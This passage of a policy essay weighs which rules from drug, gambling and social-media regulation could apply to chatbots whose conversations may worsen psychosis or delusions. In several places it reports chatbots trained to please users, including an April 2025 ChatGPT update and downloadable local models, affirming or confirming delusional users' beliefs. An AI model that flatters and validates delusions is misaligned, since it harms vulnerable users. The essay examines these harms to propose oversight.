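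The safeguards for clozapine and abacavir are the least suited to chatbots because they depend on a prescriber and a good test. A doctor can use a blood count to decide whether a patient should stop clozapine, but a developer has only text, and most of the users it flagged for psychosis would not have it. Requiring a prescription for ChatGPT would also shut out the many people who use it because they can't see a therapist.

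The reporting system for medicines carries over much better because it relies mainly on information the maker already has. A developer could report serious incidents within 15 days, as American drug makers do, and include the model version and the number of users.

Drug regulators' control over product changes could apply to chatbots only in a modified form, because no developer can precede every update with a trial large enough to detect a 10% rise in psychosis. A developer could instead test each update on long conversations with simulated delusional users, much as car makers crash-test new cars. It could then release the update to 1% of users before everyone else. For ChatGPT that would be about 10 million people, enough to detect a 10% change in the share flagged each week for possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI did try its April 2025 update on a small sample of users first,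 but it learned only that they seemed to like it.

The most useful rule to borrow from gambling is the duty to watch for harm and act on it. Chatbot developers can see users' distress as clearly as gambling operators can see deposits, and often nobody else can. But a message is harder to interpret than a £5,000 deposit, because a message about angels may come from a psychotic user, a priest or a poet. The duty should therefore require mild responses to uncertain signs and stronger ones only when the evidence is clear. Conversations are also far more private than deposits, so a scheme that shared them between companies, as the British white paper proposed for data about gamblers, would be hard to defend. A self-exclusion scheme that covered every large chatbot would need to share only a name and a date.

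Chatbot developers have a different conflict of interest from gambling companies. A user on a flat subscription who talks all night costs the developer more in computing and pays nothing extra, though heavy users may be less likely to cancel, and advertising would reward longer conversations. The bigger problem is that ordinary users like agreement, and a developer that trains its chatbot to please them can make it more dangerous for a few people without earning anything from those few. A levy on revenue from harmful use would not address this, so outsiders need to test the chatbots themselves.

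Age limits on social media are easy to copy, and legislators have copied them, but the limits do not protect adults. Copying Europe's rule that lets approved researchers demand internal data would be more useful, because the data could help measure harm to users of any age.

The burden of proof is the hardest part of drug regulation to transfer to chatbots. If OpenAI had been required to prove ChatGPT safe before releasing it, as a drug maker must, a billion people might still be waiting for it. But injured users can't prove how often a detector fails or what a model does after 300 hours of conversation, because only the company has the records. It would be fairer to make developers prove that their safeguards work and plaintiffs prove what happened to them.

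Even well-designed rules for ChatGPT would not reach every chatbot. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* describes two children whose seizures were set off by novelty pens, which the broadcasting limits don't cover. Anyone can download a language model and run it at home, and in tests four such models confirmed delusions far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Few people will go to that trouble, but someone angry that ChatGPT no longer affirms his mission has more reason to than most.
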